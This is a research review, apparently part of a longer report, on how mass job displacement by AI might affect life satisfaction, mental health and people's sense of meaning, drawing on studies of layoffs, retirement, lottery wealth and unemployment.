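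The result depends on how researchers measure exposure. When Giuntella and colleagues used workers' own reports of how much AI they encountered, more exposed workers were slightly less satisfied with their lives and jobs. A 2023 draft had also found that satisfaction fell after 2015 among workers in exposed occupations. The data end two years before ChatGPT, so they cover earlier, much weaker AI.

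Newer surveys have mixed results. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, a 2026 survey of employed Americans, found that people who used AI for more tasks were slightly more satisfied with their lives, by about 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. But *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, based on more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found that AI exposure was weakly associated with lower wellbeing. Its measure of exposure included software that assigns people's tasks and tracks their work.

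Both results could be right if people benefit from using AI as a tool but dislike being managed by it. Workers who controlled robots similarly kept their autonomy. The American result could just as plausibly be due to selection, because people with good jobs may have more opportunity to use AI.

Fear of losing a job to AI may already do some harm, just as life satisfaction often falls before a layoff. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes a survey of IT workers in which those who thought they were more likely to be displaced tended to overwork and burn out. The link was strongest among people who found their work most meaningful.

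All these studies cover people who still have jobs, so they are poor evidence about people who have lost their jobs to AI. The health and mood of that second group could be much worse.

### Losing a job to a machine or to a person

A laid-off worker may care whether a person or a robot takes over the job. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni tested this in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), using experiments and surveys in which people mostly judged hypothetical situations. Participants tended to prefer that other workers be replaced by a person, but more of them preferred a robot when they imagined losing their own job.

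The reason seems to be that being replaced by a machine threatens self-worth less. A worker replaced by a colleague may conclude that the colleague is better, but people are less inclined to compare themselves with software. But participants also thought being replaced by a machine was worse for their economic future, because a machine can make their skills obsolete at every firm.

Losing a job to AI might therefore cause less shame but more hopelessness than an ordinary layoff. If so, the net effect is probably bad, because life satisfaction among unemployed German men depended much more on whether they expected to find work than on how common unemployment was. Imagined reactions are also unreliable, so someone who feels unthreatened by a robot in an experiment may feel differently after a year without work.

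### Can a job lose its meaning before it disappears?

In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that AI could harm workers without replacing them. In his model, people find a job meaningful because they like to produce something useful and like to know that they are needed to produce it. A machine that could do the job weakens only the second reason, even if the employer never uses the machine.

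A translator earns $4,000 a month (all figures in this example are invented). Her translations are worth 100 points to readers. If she stopped, a less skilled colleague would produce translations worth 60, so she makes a difference of 40 points. Each point of that difference gives her job satisfaction worth $20 a month. A software company then shows that its machine can produce translations worth 90.

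| | Before the demonstration | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her translations | 100 | 100 |
| Value without her | 60 | 90 |
| Difference she makes | 40 | 10 |
| What that difference is worth to her | $800 | $200 |
| Monthly wage needed to keep her | $4,000 | $4,600 |
| Monthly cost of the machine, including its errors | $4,300 | $4,300 |

The demonstration makes the translator more expensive than the machine, although the machine has not improved and she translates as well as ever. The software company can now charge up to $4,600 for the machine, when nobody would have paid more than $4,000 before. Part of its profit comes from making her work less rewarding, a harm that Gans calls a "meaning externality".

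If her contract fixes her wage, she bears some of the loss. If the job was $300 a month better for her than her next best option, she would accept a loss of $300 a month, but her employer would have to cover the other $300 or she would leave.

The model assumes that workers care a lot about being hard to replace, but there are reasons to doubt this. Most employees already know that someone else could do their job. If a colleague could take over a cashier's till, she already makes little difference in Gans's sense, and a machine that could do her job would barely reduce it. In the Rohingya trial, almost anyone in the camp could have done the job, but it still improved people's mental health. The loss is probably greatest for people with rare skills, such as surgeons or composers.

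Gans also acknowledges, as SmarterArticles notes, that the model counts lost meaning as harm even when that meaning rested on a false belief, such as a doctor's conviction that no machine could match her diagnoses.

The robot studies do not test the model directly, because installing a robot changes people's tasks as well as their beliefs. In Norwegian research cited by Nikolova and colleagues, robots also made workers more afraid of being replaced, and the fear lowered their job satisfaction. For a good test, researchers would need to show a randomly chosen group of workers a convincing machine that can do their work, while keeping their tasks and pay the same. The workers' jobs would have to be secure, so that fear alone could not explain any change. Researchers would then need to measure what wage the workers would need to stay and how meaningful they found their jobs. They would need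 to measure meaning for at least a year, since people might get used to knowing that a machine can do their work.

### Does AI take over the tasks people enjoy?

The effect on meaning also depends on which tasks AI can do. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* that tasks people associate with happiness or a sense of agency may be more exposed to AI than others, although many people hope it will remove drudgery. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well, then used language models to predict how workers would rate 10,131 tasks.

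Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, freedom and enjoyment, and the less exposed ones with emotional awareness, personal contact and building relationships.

The evidence is still thin. Most of the 10,131 ratings come from a model imitating workers, and as few as three people rated each of the original tasks. Ranjit and colleagues focused on work done on a computer, so the result does not mean that AI threatens enjoyable tasks more than it threatens manual ones like stacking shelves. They also measured exposure from patents, which indicate what AI might do or speed up, not what employers use it for. A designer who uses AI to produce ten sketches in an hour may enjoy her work more, but if her employer has the AI do the drawing instead, she may spend most of her day in meetings with clients.

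## Which findings would carry over to mass displacement by AI?

A finding about people who stopped working carries over to mass displacement by AI if the cause of the effect still operates and the people displaced resemble those studied. Layoffs harm people partly by taking away their income, colleagues and standing. An accountant replaced by AI would lose all three, so that finding probably applies to her. But laid-off workers mostly recover by finding another job, which she would struggle to do if few jobs were left.

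Researchers have measured how work relates to meaning only in societies where most adults organise their lives around a job. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, the economist Susskind (2023) doubts that the same relationship would hold if most adults had no job.

The table applies the rule to ten findings from earlier sections. The verdicts are judgements, and they concern people who already have jobs when AI begins to displace workers on a large scale.

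| Finding | Main evidence | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs harm mental health and life satisfaction | Sterud and colleagues; Gedikli and colleagues | Likely | The same kinds of people would lose income, status and prospects |
| Symptoms mostly recede after re-employment | Sterud and colleagues | Unlikely | Recovery depends on a new job, and few would exist |
| Past unemployment leaves scars | Lucas and colleagues | Partly | It applies to people who find other work, but many would not |
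| Retirement has almost no average effect on health | Filomena and Picchio | Partly | It applies to people near pension age, but not clearly to younger ones |
| Being forced out is worse than choosing to leave | Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller | Likely | Displaced workers would have no choice either |
| Memory declines slightly faster after work ends | Schmitz and Westphal | Partly | Daily life may become less demanding, but almost all the evidence concerns people over 50 |
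| Wealth raises life satisfaction for years | Lindqvist and colleagues | Likely | Money would still relieve financial worry, though a payment that only replaces a wage is not a gain |
| Lottery winners mostly keep working | Cesarini and colleagues | Unlikely | They had jobs to keep, and few prizes could replace a salary |
| Unemployment hurts less where it is common | Clark, Knabe and Rätzel | Partly | There may be less shame, but there would also be less hope of a job |
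| Regional decline leads to more deaths and fewer marriages | Venkataramani and colleagues; Autor, Dorn and Hanson | Partly | Places would again lose their employers, but a richer country could afford to do more for them |

### Why retirees are a poor guide to younger people

Retirement is the most reassuring precedent, but retirees are old, have finished a career and live among people who expect them to rest. None of this is true of a displaced 40-year-old, so whether the findings on retirement carry over depends on which of these conditions protects retirees.

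How much worse off people are without a paid job seems to depend a good deal on whether they are expected to have one. *The Social Norm to Work*, a study of European survey data, compares the wellbeing of employed people with that of people who are unemployed, retired or homemakers. The gap between employed men and men who had been unemployed for a short time was about seven times the gap between employed and retired men. For long-term unemployed men, it was eleven times. Among women, the gaps were five and six times as large. Homemakers were not clearly worse off than employed people.

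Selection could explain part of this, since many homemakers chose their role and live with a partner who earns. An accepted reason for not working also doesn't always protect wellbeing. In the same data, people who could not work because of a disability were worse off than the short-term unemployed, probably because of their health.

A government could try to give displaced workers the standing of retirees by lowering the pension age. Hetschko and colleagues found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired, which suggests this would help. But those Germans retired at about the same age as their friends. A 35-year-old pensioner whose friends all had jobs would have the official status of a retiree but no friends who shared it, and he might still have to explain why he wasn't working. The change would probably help more at 58 than at 35, though nobody has tested it at 35.

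The evidence on memory is also mostly about older people. Rogelberg (2026), in *Economists have found an answer to slowing cognitive decline*, cites a 2025 analysis in which about 35 percent of Americans unemployed for more than 24 weeks were over 55. So even among today's long-term unemployed, about two-thirds are at ages the retirement studies barely cover.

### What if there is no job to go back to?

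The average harm from layoffs depends heavily on how many people find work again. Suppose that being unemployed raises symptoms of depression and anxiety by 0.19 SD, as Sterud and colleagues estimate, and that people who find a job recover completely. About 66 percent of displaced Americans were working again by January 2026. With that rate of return, the average across everyone displaced would be

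0.34 × 0.19 = 0.06 SD

If only 20 percent of displaced people found work, the average harm per displaced person would more than double, to 0.8 × 0.19 = 0.15 SD, even though being unemployed would feel no worse than it does today.

*Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment*, a panel study, suggests that most of the harm from unemployment comes at once, so permanent unemployment might not get much worse each year. Unemployment itself lowered life satisfaction by 0.74 SD, and ten further years of unemployment lowered it by another 0.27 SD, mainly through money worries and a loss of social support. Emotional wellbeing fell by 0.36 SD and did not clearly change with time. These SDs measure how much one person's answers vary over the years, which is usually less than the variation between people, so the figures look larger than those in other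 studies. But few people stay unemployed for ten years, and those who do are unusual.

People who did find new jobs could still be less satisfied with their lives long afterwards. Richter, Brähler and colleagues (2020), in *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction*, report a lasting effect in a 20-year study of East Germans. Many of the participants' neighbours had lost jobs in the same years, so sharing the experience evidently did not prevent the effect.

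### Would the shame disappear?

Part of the shame of unemployment depends on other people having jobs, so it should fade as more people lose theirs, but the evidence for this is weak. Picchio and Ubaldi found that unemployment did more harm to health where the unemployment rate was higher. An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, found that the rate made no difference to the link between unemployment and mental health.

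These results don't necessarily contradict the studies in which unemployed men felt relatively better where unemployment was common. When the unemployment rate rises from 5 to 15 percent, most people still work, so the expectation that people work may barely weaken while the chance of finding a job falls sharply. Relief from shame might outweigh the harm from worse job prospects only if most people had no job.

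Howley and Knight's study of English neighbourhoods comes closest to mass displacement. If the gap in distress between employed and unemployed people kept shrinking at the rate they found, it would disappear where about 76 percent of working-age adults were shut out of work. The data stop well short of that level, so this isn't a forecast. Both groups could still be unhappy at that point, since the gap narrowed partly because employed people felt worse.

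### People who never expected to work

No study covers a large group of adults who grew up expecting never to work, in a society where nobody else worked either. Gulf citizens, housewives and aristocrats all lived alongside people who worked.

Susskind looks further back, to ancient Greece, for evidence that a life without paid work could carry respect. Plato's ideal state denied citizenship to artisans, and Thebes reportedly barred from office anyone who had worked in a trade within the past ten years. Free men in those cities did not need a trade to feel they mattered. But they had politics and war to occupy them, and they defined their worth partly by looking down on those who worked, many of them slaves. The example shows that people can despise paid work, but not that a whole population can live well without it.

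AI could also change the conditions in which all these studies took place. Barnett and colleagues expect it to cure chronic diseases, reverse ageing and provide unlimited personalised entertainment. The medical advances alone could outweigh a good deal of harm. Becoming disabled seems to lower life satisfaction more than unemployment does, so if treatments prevented most disability, the people who avoided it would gain more than a typical unemployed person loses. Treatments for heart disease would also reduce the number of deaths that follow a layoff, even if layoffs still raised the death rate by the same percentage.

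Better entertainment is a less certain benefit. According to Stevenson, the average time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, and most of the fall came before the pandemic. Phones, streaming and games improved a lot over those years. This doesn't prove that they caused the decline, but it gives reason to doubt that people with more free time and better entertainment would see more of each other. Marinescu, drawing on the philosopher John Danaher, also worries that companies may use AI to capture people's attention for profit and draw them away from what they care about.

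### Three scenarios

Earlier figures allow a rough calculation of how life satisfaction might change. In the earlier example of a 20 percent fall in household income, money accounts for 0.08 SD of the 0.25 SD gap between unemployed and employed people. The other 0.17 SD comes from everything else, including status, company and prospects. For any other change in household income, the Swedish lottery results imply

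change in life satisfaction = 0.25 × log(new income ÷ old income) ÷ log(1.94)

The table shows the results in standard deviations (SD). Where the SD is 2 points on the scale from 0 to 10, 0.1 SD is 0.2 points.

| Situation | Money | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half pay, sole earner, most others work | −0.26 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Half pay, partner earns the same wage, most others work | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
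| Full pay, most others work | 0 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Nobody needs to work, income unchanged | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nobody needs to work, income doubles | +0.26 | Unknown | Unknown |

If the whole gap is only 0.1 SD, as the strictest studies estimate, "everything else" falls to 0.02 SD and the first three totals become −0.28, −0.13 and −0.02.

**People laid off on half pay while most others work** would be most like long-term unemployed people who receive benefits. Their life satisfaction would clearly fall, by between 0.1 and 0.4 SD. How much of that fall would come from losing income is especially uncertain. For a sole earner, the lottery data are consistent with an income effect anywhere from less than 0.1 to about 0.45 SD, and losing money may hurt more than winning it helps. Men's risk of death would also be higher for several years, perhaps by as much as the 44 percent seen after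 the Swedish plant closures.

The average gap already includes a good deal of pessimism about finding work, since only 5 percent of the unemployed men in the German panel expected to find it easily. It may not need a further adjustment for the loss of hope among people displaced by AI, who would have little prospect of another job. The data cover only the first few years of unemployment, because most people in the studies eventually found work or retired.

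**Laid off on full pay while most others work.** No group closely matches this case, and the nearest ones had different outcomes from one another. British furloughed workers kept most of their pay and did almost as well as people who kept working, but they expected to go back. The Dutch civil servants who accepted an offer to retire early lived longer. The Austrian men who left work early through extended unemployment benefits died sooner, though they were not on full pay.

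Life satisfaction would probably fall slightly, by up to about 0.2 SD, while daily mood might not change. In Knabe and colleagues' diaries, long-term unemployed and employed people had almost the same average mood, even though the unemployed had lost income as well. The effect on mental health is harder to judge. In the Rohingya trial, about 70 percent of the benefit of a job came from something other than the money, so people who lost their jobs might still suffer much of the harm even on full pay. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* also found that the size of unemployment benefits did not change the link between unemployment and mental health. But those benefits rarely replace a whole wage, and no study has followed people who lost their jobs for good and kept all their pay.

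How the job ends could matter as much as the payment. Staff whose employer offers them full pay to leave, and lets them refuse, would be more like the Dutch civil servants than the Austrians.

**If nobody needs to work and income is secure**, life satisfaction would most likely stay the same or rise. Retirees are the closest large group to people in this position, and retirement does them little harm on average. Unemployed Germans gained 0.2 to 0.3 points of life satisfaction when they retired, so people without jobs might also gain if nobody expected them to work. If incomes also doubled, life satisfaction might rise by a further 0.26 SD, or about half a point.

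Data are most limited on this question. Lottery winners became richer than their neighbours, and some of their satisfaction may have come from the comparison, which would disappear if everyone's income doubled. Lindqvist and colleagues also found much smaller effects on happiness and mental health than on life satisfaction. Retired Europeans' memory declined by about 0.06 SD a year, but this rate can't be reliably applied to people who never work, because it comes from people in their sixties and no one has studied a whole adult life without work. Applied from age 20 to 65, it would give an implausible loss of 2.7 SD, enough to put an average person below more than 99 percent of others.

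### Would it be like a rich early retirement?

Barnett and colleagues are the most optimistic. They expect wages to collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but they also expect most people to become much better off. Machines would produce far more, and people would live on investments and government payments. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

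The sums are plausible if output grows that much. With roughly 270 million adults, the payments would come to about $40 trillion a year, which is more than the American economy now produces but only about an eighth of an economy ten times as large. Someone whose income tripled from $50,000 to $150,000 would gain about 0.41 SD in life satisfaction by the formula above, more than twice the 0.17 SD that unemployed people seem to lose for reasons other than money. This estimate is evidence against the claim that no payment could make up for lost work, although it extends the lottery results well beyond the prizes that most of the winners received.

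The weaker part of Barnett and colleagues' case is the claim that everyone would get the money. They point out that social spending in rich countries has risen over a century from single digits to between 15 and 35 percent of national income, and they expect the trend to continue. But governments built those programmes while they depended on workers to pay taxes and produce nearly everything. A state that gets its revenue from machines may face less pressure to share it. Barnett and colleagues accept that people without assets could "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, but most people live elsewhere.

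Stevenson accepts that AI could bring enormous wealth but fears most people would wait a long time for it. Her example is Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per head grew while real wages barely rose. Life expectancy did not improve much until the 1870s. The typical person born as the new machines spread had stopped working before people like them benefited.

The scenarios support her emphasis on distribution. For a sole earner, receiving full pay instead of half pay adds 0.26 SD, which is more than the estimated loss from everything else. An extra $10,000 a year adds about 0.15 SD for someone with an income of $20,000 but only 0.02 SD for someone with $200,000. So if most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, average income could rise sharply while average life satisfaction barely changed.

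Stevenson's second fear is that expectations about who deserves respect would change more slowly than the economy. The early-retirement comparison doesn't address this, because retirees have an accepted place in society that took generations to establish. A law that made 18 the pension age would not by itself create such a place for 25-year-olds. The end of child labour, which Barnett and colleagues offer as a precedent, supports Stevenson's view at least as much as theirs, because school replaced work. She describes how the spread of American high schools gave teenagers new routes to status as well as to better jobs.

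### Is meaning harder to replace than income?

Money that people can count on probably produces a lasting gain in life satisfaction, as it did for Swedish lottery winners. Marinescu argues that giving people more money does not necessarily improve their wellbeing in the long run, and cites the American cash trial, in which the benefits soon faded, but the payments in that trial were temporary.

Her claim is stronger for purpose. In Stevenson's comparison of countries, people in poor nations reported more of it than people in rich ones. In research by Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener that Stevenson cites, this difference disappeared once they accounted for religion. So money doesn't seem to give people purpose, but religion apparently can, and people can practise a religion without a job.

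Marinescu takes two more specific worries from Danaher. People might feel less achievement if their actions no longer made a difference to the world, which Danaher calls the severance problem, and they might have fewer chances to do something of value for others. Unpaid roles can meet both needs today. Retired volunteers in Baltimore schools felt that they were contributing more to the next generation, but this was possible because the children needed their help. If an AI tutor taught reading better than any volunteer, the same programme might do less for the volunteers, even if the schools kept it running.

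She also wonders what would get people to pursue what matters to them, as wages get them to work. The American cash trial and Marienthal both suggest that free time alone is not enough, so clubs, courses and volunteer programmes might need to expect people to turn up rather than just be open to them.

Susskind doubts that most people depend on work for meaning. When a survey in 17 rich countries asked people what made their lives meaningful, only a quarter mentioned their job or career. About half of American workers say they get a sense of identity from their job, and almost 40 percent of British people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. He concludes that a job can be enough to give someone meaning, but people can also find it elsewhere.

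He acknowledges that the same survey can support the opposite view, because work was among the three most common answers in 12 of the 17 countries. People may also not notice what a job gives them until they lose it. The Rohingya trial gives some reason to doubt that work matters only where most people have jobs.

Susskind's claim that people differ fits the evidence better than any claim about people in general. In Jacobs's survey, most workers said they would give up their job for a guaranteed salary, but a sizeable minority would refuse even a larger sum. A payment might therefore be enough for some people but not for those who would lose something money can't replace.

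Susskind separates the economic problem of giving people an income from the problem of giving them meaning. A basic income and a guaranteed job both solve the first. People who believe meaning depends on work tend to prefer the guaranteed job, and those who think people will find it elsewhere tend to prefer the basic income. If people differ as much as the surveys suggest, a government could offer both and let each person choose whether to work. Having that choice seems to protect people who leave work early.

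### The generation in between

Scripter (2026) argues in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living* that a society without work might suit people who grew up in it and still be hard on those who lived through the transition. He is responding to philosophers who reassure workers that family, sport or volunteering can replace a job. He grants that these can be excellent sources of meaning, but argues that people cannot always switch to them, because commitments build up over many years. A designer who has spent three decades learning her craft can't simply decide to care as much about the violin, and she may lack the training to enjoy playing it.

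Scripter distinguishes two kinds of loss that AI could cause together. In a "meaning whack", a person suddenly loses something that gave their life meaning. In a "meaning wipe", a whole kind of role disappears. A lorry driver who loses his job today suffers a meaning whack, but he can look for work at another firm and still think of himself as a driver. If self-driving lorries replaced all drivers within a few years, he would suffer both kinds of loss.

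This argument is philosophical, and Scripter has no data on displaced workers' sense of purpose. But existing research fits one of its predictions: if meaning depends on what a person has built their life around, those most attached to their work should suffer most when they lose it. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* found that unemployed people's mental health was more closely related to how central work was to their lives than to their skills or demographic characteristics. The argument applies less well to people who never cared much for their job, and Scripter does not claim that all work is meaningful.

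On this view, the speed of automation matters. Scripter quotes the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who contrasts adjusting to household appliances one at a time over a life with having "in five years, to experience the progress of a century". If an occupation shrinks slowly enough, everyone in it can finish their career, but if it disappears in five years, most of its workers will lose their jobs mid-career. Both changes could eventually lead to the same society, but the faster one would hurt many more people.

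The transition would also last much longer than the layoffs. Someone who is 22 when most jobs disappear and lives to 85 would spend 63 years in a society with little paid work, after preparing for a society where people had jobs. For most of that time, older people who had once had careers would live alongside younger people who never had. The findings on layoffs and forced exits would apply mainly to the older group.

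Lederman thinks that generations who have never known work may have nothing to grieve for. That is plausible, but it depends on what they grow up expecting. The Swedish school-leavers who could not find work had no career to lose, yet they still had worse mental health at 42. Their schools had prepared them for jobs, and most of their classmates found one. Children who grow up expecting to work during the transition could be disappointed too, even if they never have a job.
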